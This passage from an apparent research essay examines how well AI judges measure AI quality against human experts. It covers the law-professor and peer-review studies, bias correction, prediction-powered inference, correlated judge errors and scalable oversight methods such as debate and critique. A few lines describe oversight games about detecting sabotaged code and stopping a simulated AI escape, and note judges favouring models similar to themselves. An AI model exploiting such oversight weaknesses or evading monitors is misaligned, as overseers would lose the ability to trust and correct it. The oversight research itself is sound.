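Other comparisons of human and AI reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a 2026 study by Rajakumar and colleagues of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study by Zancanaro and colleagues of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Two of the journal's editors, who did not know which reviews were machine-written, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

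The human reviewers' advantage in variety at *BMJ Open* fits the finding that human reviewers rarely repeat one another. Pairwise comparisons miss variety in reviews, as they do in fiction, so three AI reviews of a paper could each be preferred to a human one and still raise fewer distinct objections between them than three human reviews would. In the Nature-family study, three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the specific criticisms that human reviewers had made, though they commented on most of the same parts of the papers.

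Authors can also judge reviews, since they know their papers better than any editor. Li describes two studies that asked them to. In one, by Lemberger and colleagues, authors rated human reviews better on everything except clarity and politeness. In the other, by Biswas and colleagues, the organisers of a large AI conference added an AI review to the human ones for each of nearly 23,000 papers. Authors preferred the AI's review in more categories, but said its main faults were weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and excessive length.

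Authors have an obvious interest in reviews that require little work from them, as Li admits. At the conference, they also did not have to answer the AI's comments, whereas journals normally require a reply to every point. A list of 30 small suggestions is much more welcome when the author can ignore 25 of them than when each needs a written response. Which review is better may therefore depend on whether the author has to answer every comment.

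### Sixteen professors of contract law

The judges in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) were better placed to assess the work, because it was short and they teach the subject. Sixteen professors from fourteen US law schools, who all use the same contracts textbook, wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about the facts of a case or the meaning of a rule. Others had no settled answer, such as whether there is a principled reason to enforce some changes to a contract when only one side gives something up.

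Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the textbook. The professors compared pairs of answers without knowing the source and chose the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers. Some of the 2,918 comparisons were between two AI answers. When comparing an AI answer with a professor's, they chose the AI's 75.3% of the time.

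All sixteen professors preferred the AI's answers overall, and the least enthusiastic preferred them in 56% of comparisons. They flagged 3.5% of the AI's answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The AI's lead was similar for questions of fact and questions of judgement. Unlike the Harvard editors, the professors could check each answer against their own knowledge in a minute or two, so their verdict is strong evidence that the AI's answers were better by the professors' standard.

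The professors' results varied widely around the average. The best professor won 51% of comparisons with the AI systems, and the worst won 3%. One professor's answers were flagged as harmful almost 40% of the time, and another's 1% of the time. The AI systems therefore did much better than the average professor in the study and about as well as the best.

The professors also worked under conditions that favoured the AI. They were told to spend no more than three minutes on an answer and to avoid research, as if a queue of students were waiting and a meeting were about to start. These conditions reasonably imitate the minutes after a lecture, but they don't test what a professor could write in half an hour. In a real conversation, the professor could also ask what the student had misunderstood.

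The researchers told the AI systems to keep to the length of the professors' own sample answers, usually 50 to 108 words. Longer answers still won more often. A statistical model based on length and six other features of the writing predicted a smaller AI lead than the professors' choices produced, so these features cannot explain the whole lead.

Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and they appear to be among the paper's authors. Professors have little reason to want a chatbot to outperform them, so their apparent authorship is less troubling than it would be in a company's study of its own product. Salinas and colleagues did not measure what students learned from either kind of answer.

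### Validating a judge against the professors

The professors had no time to judge newer models, so Salinas and colleagues looked for an AI judge to stand in for them. They chose Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, which had no entry in the contest, and told it to act as an experienced professor of contract law.

They tested Maverick on 754 pairs of answers that the professors had judged. For each professor, they took the majority verdict of the others on each pair, leaving out ties, and compared how often the professor and Maverick matched it on the same pairs. Maverick matched the majority about as often as the professor who did so most often, and more often than most of the sixteen.

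This is a better check than most reports provide, because it compares the AI judge with experts on identical material and shows how well an expert does at the same task. Its weakness is that the AI answers usually won. The professors preferred Gemini's answer to a professor's 76% of the time, so a rule that always picked Gemini's would match an individual professor's choice that often. Two professors who judged the same pair of Gemini and professor answers agreed between 65% and 77% of the time, depending on the type of question. An AI judge that knew no law but could recognise machine prose might therefore look as reliable as a good professor.

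The rule would not help Maverick choose between two AI answers, so it probably does not explain all of Maverick's success. Salinas and colleagues could measure how much it explains by looking only at the pairs in which most professors preferred their colleague's answer. If Maverick also preferred the colleague's answer in most of those pairs, it would have shown some ability to judge legal answers. If it mostly chose the AI's answer, it would share the preference for machine text found in other AI judges.

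After the test, Maverick judged 42,652 comparisons covering nine more systems. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and the human professors last. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the gap between the strongest models and expert instructors has widened since the professors did their judging in August 2025.

The claim that the newer models also beat the average professor is quite safe and hardly depends on Maverick. By the professors' own judgments, two AI systems beat most of the professors, and it would be surprising if much stronger models did worse on the same 40 questions. The order of the newer models is less certain. Maverick ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers suggest may be because Google stopped tuning its models for teaching. It could equally reflect a bias in Maverick's judging, and the researchers say the order of closely ranked systems is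 doubtful.

The claim that the gap is widening has the least support. No professor compared Claude Opus 4.7's answers with any others, and the AI systems the professors did judge were already level with the best of them. Above that level, the only evidence that one answer is better than another is the preference of a model whose agreement with experts was tested on weaker answers. The same sixteen professors could provide the missing evidence in another afternoon by comparing Claude's answers with Gemini's and with those of their best colleague, since they can still judge which of two 90-word answers about contract law is better.

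## How much human checking an AI verdict needs

The sixteen law professors could check a new AI verdict in an afternoon. The necessary size of the check depends on how much evidence the verdict provides by itself, which can be surprisingly little.

Suppose a judge picks the AI system's essay 95% of the time when it is better and 80% of the time when it is worse. A verdict for that essay multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. Someone who started out giving it a 50% chance of being better should move only to 54%, because the judge would probably have picked it either way.

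A verdict for the human essay is stronger evidence than one for the AI essay. This judge picks the human essay 20% of the time when it is better and 5% of the time when it is worse, so if the odds were even before the verdict, they are now 4 to 1 that the human essay is better. When a judge leans toward machine text, its rare verdicts for people are more informative than its other verdicts, but a win rate counts them all equally.

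### Asking the same judge again

The easiest check is to repeat the judgment. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open-weight models as judges three times each with identical settings. On pairs of chatbot conversations, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. When the judges had to identify summaries that contradicted their source, a majority vote over three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. Turning off the randomness, so that the model always gave the same answer, made the judges slightly less accurate.

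Running the AI judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces noise but not bias, and it can make the effect of bias worse. Suppose that experts prefer the human essay in a pair, but the judge picks the AI's essay in 60% of runs. The majority verdict will be wrong 65% of the time with three runs and 85% of the time with 25.

A highly repeatable judge can therefore still be a poor one. Qwen 3 8B, the small model that favoured one position about 69% of the time, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 in *Reliability without Validity*, where 1 means that a judge gives the same verdict each time.

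Rewording the instructions tests slightly more than repeating the same prompt. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repetition measures only the randomness in the model's output, while the verdicts of a judge in regular use also depend on how its instructions are worded. The paper proposes paraphrasing the instructions, and finds that three paraphrases are too few to measure the effect of wording precisely. But a judge that favors machine prose under one wording will probably favor it under the others, so people are needed to detect that bias.

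### Correcting the win rate

If experts judge some of the same pairs, their verdicts show how often the judge picks the AI's essay where they prefer it, and how often it does so where they prefer the human's. Call these rates *a* and *h*. If *b* is the share of all pairs in which experts prefer the AI's essay, the judge's win rate will be

*w* = *ab* + *h*(1 − *b*), which gives *b* = (*w* − *h*)/(*a* − *h*).

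If the observed win rate is 88%, *a* is 95% and *h* is 70%, the corrected share is 0.18 ÷ 0.25, or 72%. If *h* is 80% instead, the share is 0.08 ÷ 0.15, or 53%, which puts the AI system only slightly ahead. The result depends heavily on *h*, which few reports give.

A judge can overstate the AI's share of wins and still do well on the usual measure, overall agreement with experts. In the 72% case, the judge agrees with the experts on 77% of pairs, which is more often than experts agree with one another in some of the fields discussed earlier. But it overstates the AI's share by 16 points, and always picking the AI's essay would match the experts on 72% of pairs. The judge's kappa is only about 0.30. *Reliability without Validity* found large gaps between agreement and kappa in all 21 of its judges. On general chat questions, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people's verdicts 85% of the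 time but had a kappa of 0.51.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge matching the correct verdicts at a rate *r* can still misstate a system's score by as much as 1 − *r*. A judge with 85% agreement could be off by 15 percentage points if all its errors favoured one side.

The correction also magnifies uncertainty. In the invented test, the AI system won 90 of 100 pairs, and the true win rate with that judge could be anywhere from 83% to 94%. If *a* is known to be exactly 95% and *h* exactly 80%, the corrected share runs from 20% to 93%, so the 90 wins, which looked decisive before the correction, are not enough to tell which side the experts would prefer.

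In practice the rates are uncertain too, especially *h*, because a strong AI system leaves few pairs from which to estimate it. Suppose experts check 100 pairs and prefer the human essay in 28. Only those 28 can be used to estimate *h*. If the judge picked the AI's essay in 20 of them, the 95% interval for *h* is about 53% to 85%, and across that interval the corrected share falls from 83% to 30%. King and Worthington's three editors could not have helped much in estimating *h*, since a majority of them preferred the human review in at most two of their ten pairs.

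Yet the same 100 checks give a much better estimate if the experimenter counts the experts' votes directly. The experts preferred the AI's essay in 72 of the 100 pairs, which gives an interval of about 63% to 80%. When experts have judged a random sample of the pairs, their verdicts already provide an unbiased estimate, and correcting the AI judge's verdicts using *a* and *h* can produce a worse one.

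The formula is more useful when the rates come from a larger earlier study. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into its estimates and lets them differ between kinds of output. This matters because a judge that overlooks the merits of hurried human essays 70% of the time may do better or worse with polished ones.

### Combining a few expert verdicts with many AI verdicts

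Prediction-powered inference is a better way to use both sources. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many predictions, such as predicted protein structures. It takes the average of the predictions and subtracts their average error, which it measures on the careful sample.

For the essays, let *J* be 1 when the AI judge picks the AI system's essay and 0 otherwise, and let *E* be the expert's verdict on the same scale. With *N* pairs that only the AI judge has read and *n* pairs that both have read, the estimate is

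(average of *J* over the *N* pairs) − (average of *J* − *E* over the *n* pairs).

Suppose the judge picks the AI's essay in 88% of 2,000 pairs. In another 200 pairs that experts also judge, the judge picks the AI's essay in 176 and the experts pick it in 144. The judge's rate is 16 points higher than the experts', so the estimated share of pairs in which experts would pick the AI's essay is 88 − 16 = 72%.

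The variance of the estimate has two parts:

Var(*J* − *E*)/*n* + Var(*J*)/*N*

The second part shrinks as the AI judge reads more pairs, which costs almost nothing. The first part depends on how much the judge's errors vary from pair to pair, and only more expert verdicts can shrink it. A judge that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong is harder to correct than one that always overrates the AI by the same amount, because a few expert checks would reveal a constant error.

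With the judge in this example (*a* = 95%, *h* = 70%), the method widens the margin of error. The margin is 6.2 points with the experts' 200 verdicts alone and 6.5 with the judge's 2,000 verdicts added. Dorner and colleagues describe a version that weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are, and with the best weight it never does worse than the experts alone. Here it reduces the margin to 5.9 points. Even with unlimited AI verdicts added, the 200 expert verdicts would give only as much precision as about 227 expert verdicts alone.

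If the AI judge agreed with the experts 95% of the time, whichever essay they preferred, the margin would fall to 3.7 points. Experts working alone would need to compare about 570 pairs to get a margin that small.

The attraction of the method is that it assumes nothing about how the judge works. It does assume that the checked pairs are a random sample of the kind of pairs the claim is about, and that nobody has tuned the judge on them. Checking only the pairs that are easiest to read, or that the judge found clear-cut, breaks the first assumption. (The method has extensions for some cases in which the two groups of pairs differ.)

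The experts' verdicts must also be independent of the AI judge. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that if the people who build a reference set share the AI judges' biases, an estimate of the judges' errors will be wrong without any sign of it. An expert who reads the AI judge's reasoning before voting, or asks a chatbot which essay is stronger, could pass on the bias that the sample is supposed to measure.

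### The factor-of-two limit

Better statistical methods cannot make up for a weak judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can beat the best-weighted version of prediction-powered inference when verdicts are either right or wrong and experts check pairs drawn at random. They then calculate how much expert checking a judge can save, at most, when it is no better at judging than the evaluated system is at the task.

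For the essays, the condition is that the judge agrees with experts on at least 50% of pairs but no more than *b*, the share of pairs in which experts prefer the AI's essay. If this holds, the judge can at best double the value of each expert verdict, so an experimenter who would have needed 300 expert-checked pairs without the judge still needs at least 150, however many pairs the judge reads.

The limit is more likely to apply as the AI system gets stronger. It does not apply to a judge that agrees with experts 80% of the time if experts prefer the AI's essay in 60% of pairs, but it does if they prefer it in 90%. A judge of a given accuracy is less helpful for measuring a more lopsided result, because agreeing with the experts becomes easy except on the rare pairs that humans win. Even when the limit does not apply, the reduction in human checking may be small. The judge in the 72% example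 agrees with experts 77% of the time, which puts it outside the limit, but its gain is only a factor of 1.14.

The table shows how this affects an estimate of a true share of 72%, with one expert verdict per pair and unlimited AI verdicts.

| Margin of error wanted | Experts alone | With the judge in the example | If the judge doubled each verdict's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 78 pairs | 69 pairs | 39 pairs |
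| ±5 points | 310 pairs | 273 pairs | 155 pairs |
| ±3 points | 861 pairs | 758 pairs | 431 pairs |

The weaker claim that experts usually prefer the AI's essays needs far less checking. If experts really prefer the AI's essay in 72% of pairs, checking about 40 pairs gives a four-in-five chance of showing that they prefer it more often than not. Confirming a specific figure, such as "the AI wins 88% of the time", takes many more pairs, yet reports tend to give such figures after a check that could at most support the weaker claim.

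In practice, the savings are often smaller than the limit allows. On a large set of multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. When GPT-4 judged pairs of chatbot answers, the savings never reached a factor of two. The models tested were from 2024, but newer models on both sides do not remove the limit, because the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the evaluated system rather than on how good either is.

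A judge can get around the limit if it is better at judging than the AI system is at writing. If it makes half as many mistakes, the largest possible reduction in human checking rises to a factor of four. Such a judge is plausible in fields where recognising good work is much easier than producing it, or where there are enough past expert decisions to train a specialised judge. Finding out whether essays are such a field requires measuring the judge's agreement with humans on a human-checked sample, so the experimenter can't skip the sample by assuming that judging is easy.

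At the top of the range, which premise 5 concerns, a judge can also rank a better system below a worse one. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and it answers 80% of them correctly. One system gets those questions right and also half of the rest, for a true score of 90%. Another gets everything right. The judge gives the first system 90%, because both give the same wrong answers to the remaining 10%, and gives the perfect system only 80%. Dorner and colleagues prove that any such judge ranks systems that are strictly better than itself in exactly the wrong order.

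This error does not always favour AI. An essay by an AI system more capable than its judge might lose for the same reason as an essay by a more capable expert. But a judge at the limit of its ability provides poor evidence in either direction, and its verdicts on easier pairs do not show where that limit is.

### Why nine judges can be worth fewer than two

Another way to save on human checking is to add more AI judges, preferably from different companies. The value of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes. If *n* judges are about equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the panel is worth

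*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation, nine judges are worth nine. With a correlation of 0.6, they are worth 9 ÷ 5.8, or about 1.6, and a hundred would be worth only 1.7. No panel can exceed 1/ρ.

Different AI judges can make many of the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs with known preferences. The three models averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

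*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the majority label counted as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%), whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges who all agreed.

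Ambiguous sentences do not account for most of those shared "errors", though some may have been reasonable readings, since people disagreed about many of the sentences. On the pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes, and Kohli estimates that ten people were worth between four and six. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

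The same pattern appears in law, where an answer key exists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Stronger models seem to share more of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same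 trend. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher against an answer key (51% to 41%). Across all nine judges, similarity still predicted the marks after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

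The obvious remedy is to mix model families, but it achieves less than one would hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges are wrong together. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

A second AI judge's accuracy can matter more than who made it. If two judges each err on 20% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of pairs. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering each judge's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found much the same with 15 open-weight models, whose verdicts on factual claims they read from the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by about 0.1 but hardly changed how often both accepted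 a false claim.

Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent, but it doesn't always make their verdicts better. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original six and 93.3% for the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok.

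Even perfectly independent judges would not solve the problem in the essay test, because they can share a preference for machine-written text without erring on the same pairs. Suppose that experts prefer the human essay, and that each of nine judges independently picks the AI's essay 60% of the time. The majority then picks the AI's essay 73% of the time, because voting cancels independent errors only when they favor different sides.

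Panels can expose some of their own errors without human help. Gorbett and colleagues show models both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Two models that accept both statements must share an error. For the models' written answers, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data. Swapping the order of two essays exposes contradictions in the same way. But it can't catch judges that consistently prefer the wrong essay, and those errors would matter most for a claim about experts.

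A panel's votes also mislead when an experimenter counts them as separate evidence. Ten judges reading the same 100 pairs of essays produce 1,000 votes, but those votes still provide information about only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues ran comparisons with ten open-weight judges. In up to 28% of those comparisons, one side's lead was statistically significant when every vote was treated as independent, but not when the votes were analyzed by pair. Experimenters should first combine the votes into one verdict per pair, and experts should then check the panel as they would check a single judge.

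### Testing by results

A human-checked sample corrects the AI judge toward the experts' verdicts, but experts can also be wrong. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) gives an example. In an earlier experiment, researchers who read proposals without knowing their source had rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than those of human experts. For the follow-up, 43 researchers each received an AI or human idea at random, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a four-page paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind.

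Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, excitement and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

Checking the AI judge against the first reviewers, however much of it was done, would not have revealed this, because a judge that copied their verdicts perfectly would have had a correction of zero and still been wrong about which ideas would hold up. Readers of a proposal have to imagine its results, and a fluent plan may make success easy to imagine. Much the same could be true of a treatment plan or a legal strategy, but less so of an essay, because its readers have the finished work in front of them.

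The study covered only 43 projects, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. A project's success also depends partly on who carries it out, although random assignment evens that out on average. The final scores were still expert opinions, though much better informed ones. The result is good evidence that early ratings can overstate the value of AI ideas, but weak evidence about how today's systems compare with researchers.

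Tests like this take too much work to replace expert ratings, since 43 results took more than 4,000 hours. But they can correct those ratings, because prediction-powered inference works with any trusted measurement, including the outcome of a project. A research funder could have an AI judge score 4,000 proposals, have experts score 400 of them and carry out 40. The funder could then measure the experts' errors against the project results and the judge's errors against the experts' scores. The funder would have to choose the 40 at random, not from the top of the ranking, because the highest scores are the most likely to be too high.

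## Overseeing AI work that experts cannot judge

Expert verdicts and later results can correct an AI judge only where they can reveal its mistakes, but premise 5 is about work that may be too good for experts to judge.

If experts can confirm that the AI system's essays are better, their verdict supports a claim of superhuman quality without an AI judge. If they can't, the only support for the claim is the AI judge's record on easier comparisons.

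Experts may be able to confirm a verdict that they would not have reached alone, which makes the first half of the dilemma less serious than it looks. For example, the AI judge might prefer the AI system's essay because the expert's essay uses "freedom" in one sense on page 2 and in another on page 9. A tired reader could miss this, but any philosopher can check it in a minute once it is pointed out. The claim then no longer depends on the judge's verdict, though the judge was useful in pointing to the evidence.

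Extrapolating beyond the tested range is sometimes reasonable. People trust a thermometer a few degrees above its calibrated range because they know how the liquid inside expands. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI judge recognises a good essay, so it is harder to justify trusting one beyond the range where it was tested.

An experimenter could at least test the extrapolation within the human range by tuning a judge on pairs of essays that first-year students can rank, then giving it pairs that students usually rank wrong and professors usually rank right. If the judge agreed with the students, it would have failed to extrapolate even from students to professors. Agreement with the professors would be encouraging but not decisive, because the judge's training data probably include plenty of writing by professors and little or none by anyone better than the best human.

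### Physics answers that experts could recheck

In some fields, experts can confirm that an AI system was right and they were wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of $2.33. The researchers asked for numerical answers so that no AI judge had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

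Astra seemed at first to have got several more problems wrong. But the experts who had supplied those problems, when consulted, found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they had corrected them, Astra's answer was right in every case. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports similar results from expert audits of six physics benchmarks, where faults in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases examined.

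The experts could confirm Astra's answers because people can find their own calculation mistakes on a second look. They knew where to look because their answers differed from Astra's, so they could have missed an error that they and Astra shared. Such errors were probably rare, since the answers were numbers that are hard to guess.

When an expert and an AI judge disagree about an essay, there is no calculation to recheck. The expert may change their mind after rereading, but that doesn't show which opinion was wrong. Chandra and colleagues describe a similar limit in physics. Physicists have some shared sense of what makes a problem interesting, though they are far from a consensus, and the researchers say that AI agents do not yet seem to have the same "taste". When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwell on details that people may find dull. The researchers base this on their own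 experience and say they cannot quantify it.

### Debate

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot fully judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes one of the best-known proposals, in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who won. The judge does not have to solve the problem. If one debater says that a long proof is valid, the other can point to a step that fails, and the judge needs to examine only that step. The method assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one against a capable opponent.

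Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. An AI judge that explains its verdict to an expert is in effect a consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

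*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on people who knew little about the topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of these judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy stayed about the same with a consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

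The improvement was statistically significant, but guessing would be right 50% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put the 95% interval for the final accuracy at roughly 47% to 68%. Debate therefore helped these judges correct false beliefs, but did not clearly make them more accurate than guessing. Weighted votes by groups of people did better, reaching 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

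A judge can also respond to how a debater argues instead of what the debater has shown. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or repeated appeals to an early impression. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and it did so whether that side accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect.

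Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had shifted the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the result does not apply to rhetoric in general. But training a debater to win would also select for effective tricks. A better defence of debate is that the method relies on the opponent to expose such tricks, and the opponent had no chance to do so here because its speeches stayed the same.

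The size of the gap between supervisor and supervised also matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) rated models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. They calculated the chance that supervision would succeed if a trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which checked a stronger one still. For a final system 400 points above the first supervisor, the chance was 51.7% in debate and between 9% and 14% in three other games, which involved finding a hidden enemy, detecting sabotaged code and stopping a simulated AI escape.

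Every step in such a chain has to work, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. The figure for debate also overstates how well debate works, because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time in a single debate. The models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that success rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger.

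All these debates had a correct answer, which the researchers used to score the judges. Two AI systems could also debate which of two essays is better. If one said that an essay misrepresented Kant, an expert could look up the passage. If they disagreed about whether a bold thesis makes up for an unanswered objection, the expert would have to rely on taste, and the more persuasive debater might win without being right. When a verdict depends partly on taste, debate can therefore correct its factual errors but may do little to improve the rest of the judgment.

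### Critique and smaller questions

A simpler method is to have one AI system answer and another criticise the answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using programming problems and abstract puzzles, with a weaker model as judge. Compared with consultancy, adding a critic raised the judges' scores in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. The scores rose mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

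Critics helped when they were better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked their claims. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critique to read. A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether these findings apply to work that a program cannot verify.

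Critique seems the easiest of these methods to use on essays, because an expert can read a specific objection and check it against the text. Establishing whether the critic is better than the judge is harder, because it requires expert verdicts. Critics can also invent faults, as some of the AI peer reviewers did, and an expert cannot easily refute a subjective complaint, such as that the tone is glib.

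Supervisors can also split a task into parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes "factored cognition", in which a person breaks a difficult task into smaller ones that each take a manageable amount of time. Similarly, in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), AI advisers that disagree work together to reduce their dispute to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify.

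Sometimes experts can check a system jointly even when none of them knows the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses "complementary labels", which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that the heart is not the cause of a patient's symptoms without knowing what is. In the simplest case, a question has *K* possible answers and the expert is equally likely to rule out any of the wrong ones. If the AI system's accuracy is *a*, it will give the ruled-out answer with probability

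*q* = (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1), so *a* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*.

With five possible answers, a system that chooses the ruled-out one 5% of the time has an accuracy of 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%, and nobody had to know any of the correct answers to measure this.

The calculation depends on each question having one correct answer. More generally, splitting a task works when the quality of the whole follows from the quality of the parts. That is roughly true of a proof, where valid steps make a valid argument. But an essay can have accurate quotations, clear paragraphs and valid arguments and still contain no interesting ideas. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that supervising a model's reasoning step by step works best in mathematics, where each step has a checkable answer, and that open-ended work often has no such answers.

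### Learning from weaker supervisors

Weak-to-strong training tries to get good judgment from a model whose teachers are less capable than it could become. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from smaller ones, as a stand-in for people training systems more capable than themselves. The larger model could become more accurate than its teacher. Goel and colleagues describe how a student that starts at 60% accuracy might reach 75% by learning from a teacher at 70%. The two models know different things, so the student can learn what the teacher knows while keeping some of what it already knew.

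In the same way, an AI judge trained on human verdicts could surpass the people who gave them. But like the averaged marks discussed earlier, it would keep any error those people share.

Researchers can tell whether a student has surpassed its teacher because they have the correct answers. A newer method, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), estimates which questions the strong model can already answer, and its tests also used questions with answer keys, in science, reading comprehension and school mathematics. If a judge of essays disagreed with its teachers on some pairs, the disagreements alone would not show whether it had surpassed them or developed odd preferences.

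Trials in which experts check the results afterwards are better suited to domains where quality depends heavily on taste. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a "sandwich" trial, in which a non-expert supervises an AI system using an oversight method, and an expert who took no part in the work then evaluates the result. If the result is about as good as it would have been under an expert's supervision, the method has made up for the missing expertise.

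The results with people have been modest. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier work by Bowman and colleagues in which a person consulting a model did better than either the person or the model alone. Its own two studies tested ways to improve on plain consultation. One showed people opposing arguments, and the other guided their research. Neither method gave an overall advantage.

For the essay test, students could pick the better essay in each pair with the help of AI critics, while professors judged the same pairs blind. The professors' verdicts would be the standard, so no answer key is needed. If the students agreed with the professors much more often with critics than without, the critics would have helped them judge work beyond their own level. The professors could then use the same critics on essays beyond their own level. Nobody could check how accurate those judgments were, so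 confidence in them would depend on how often the method had succeeded at lower levels.

Researchers have mostly studied these methods in experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production.

### When the judge's score becomes the target

AI developers also use AI judges to choose among a model's drafts and to train new models. Both uses make the judge's score less trustworthy, because they favour drafts the judge overrates as well as good ones.

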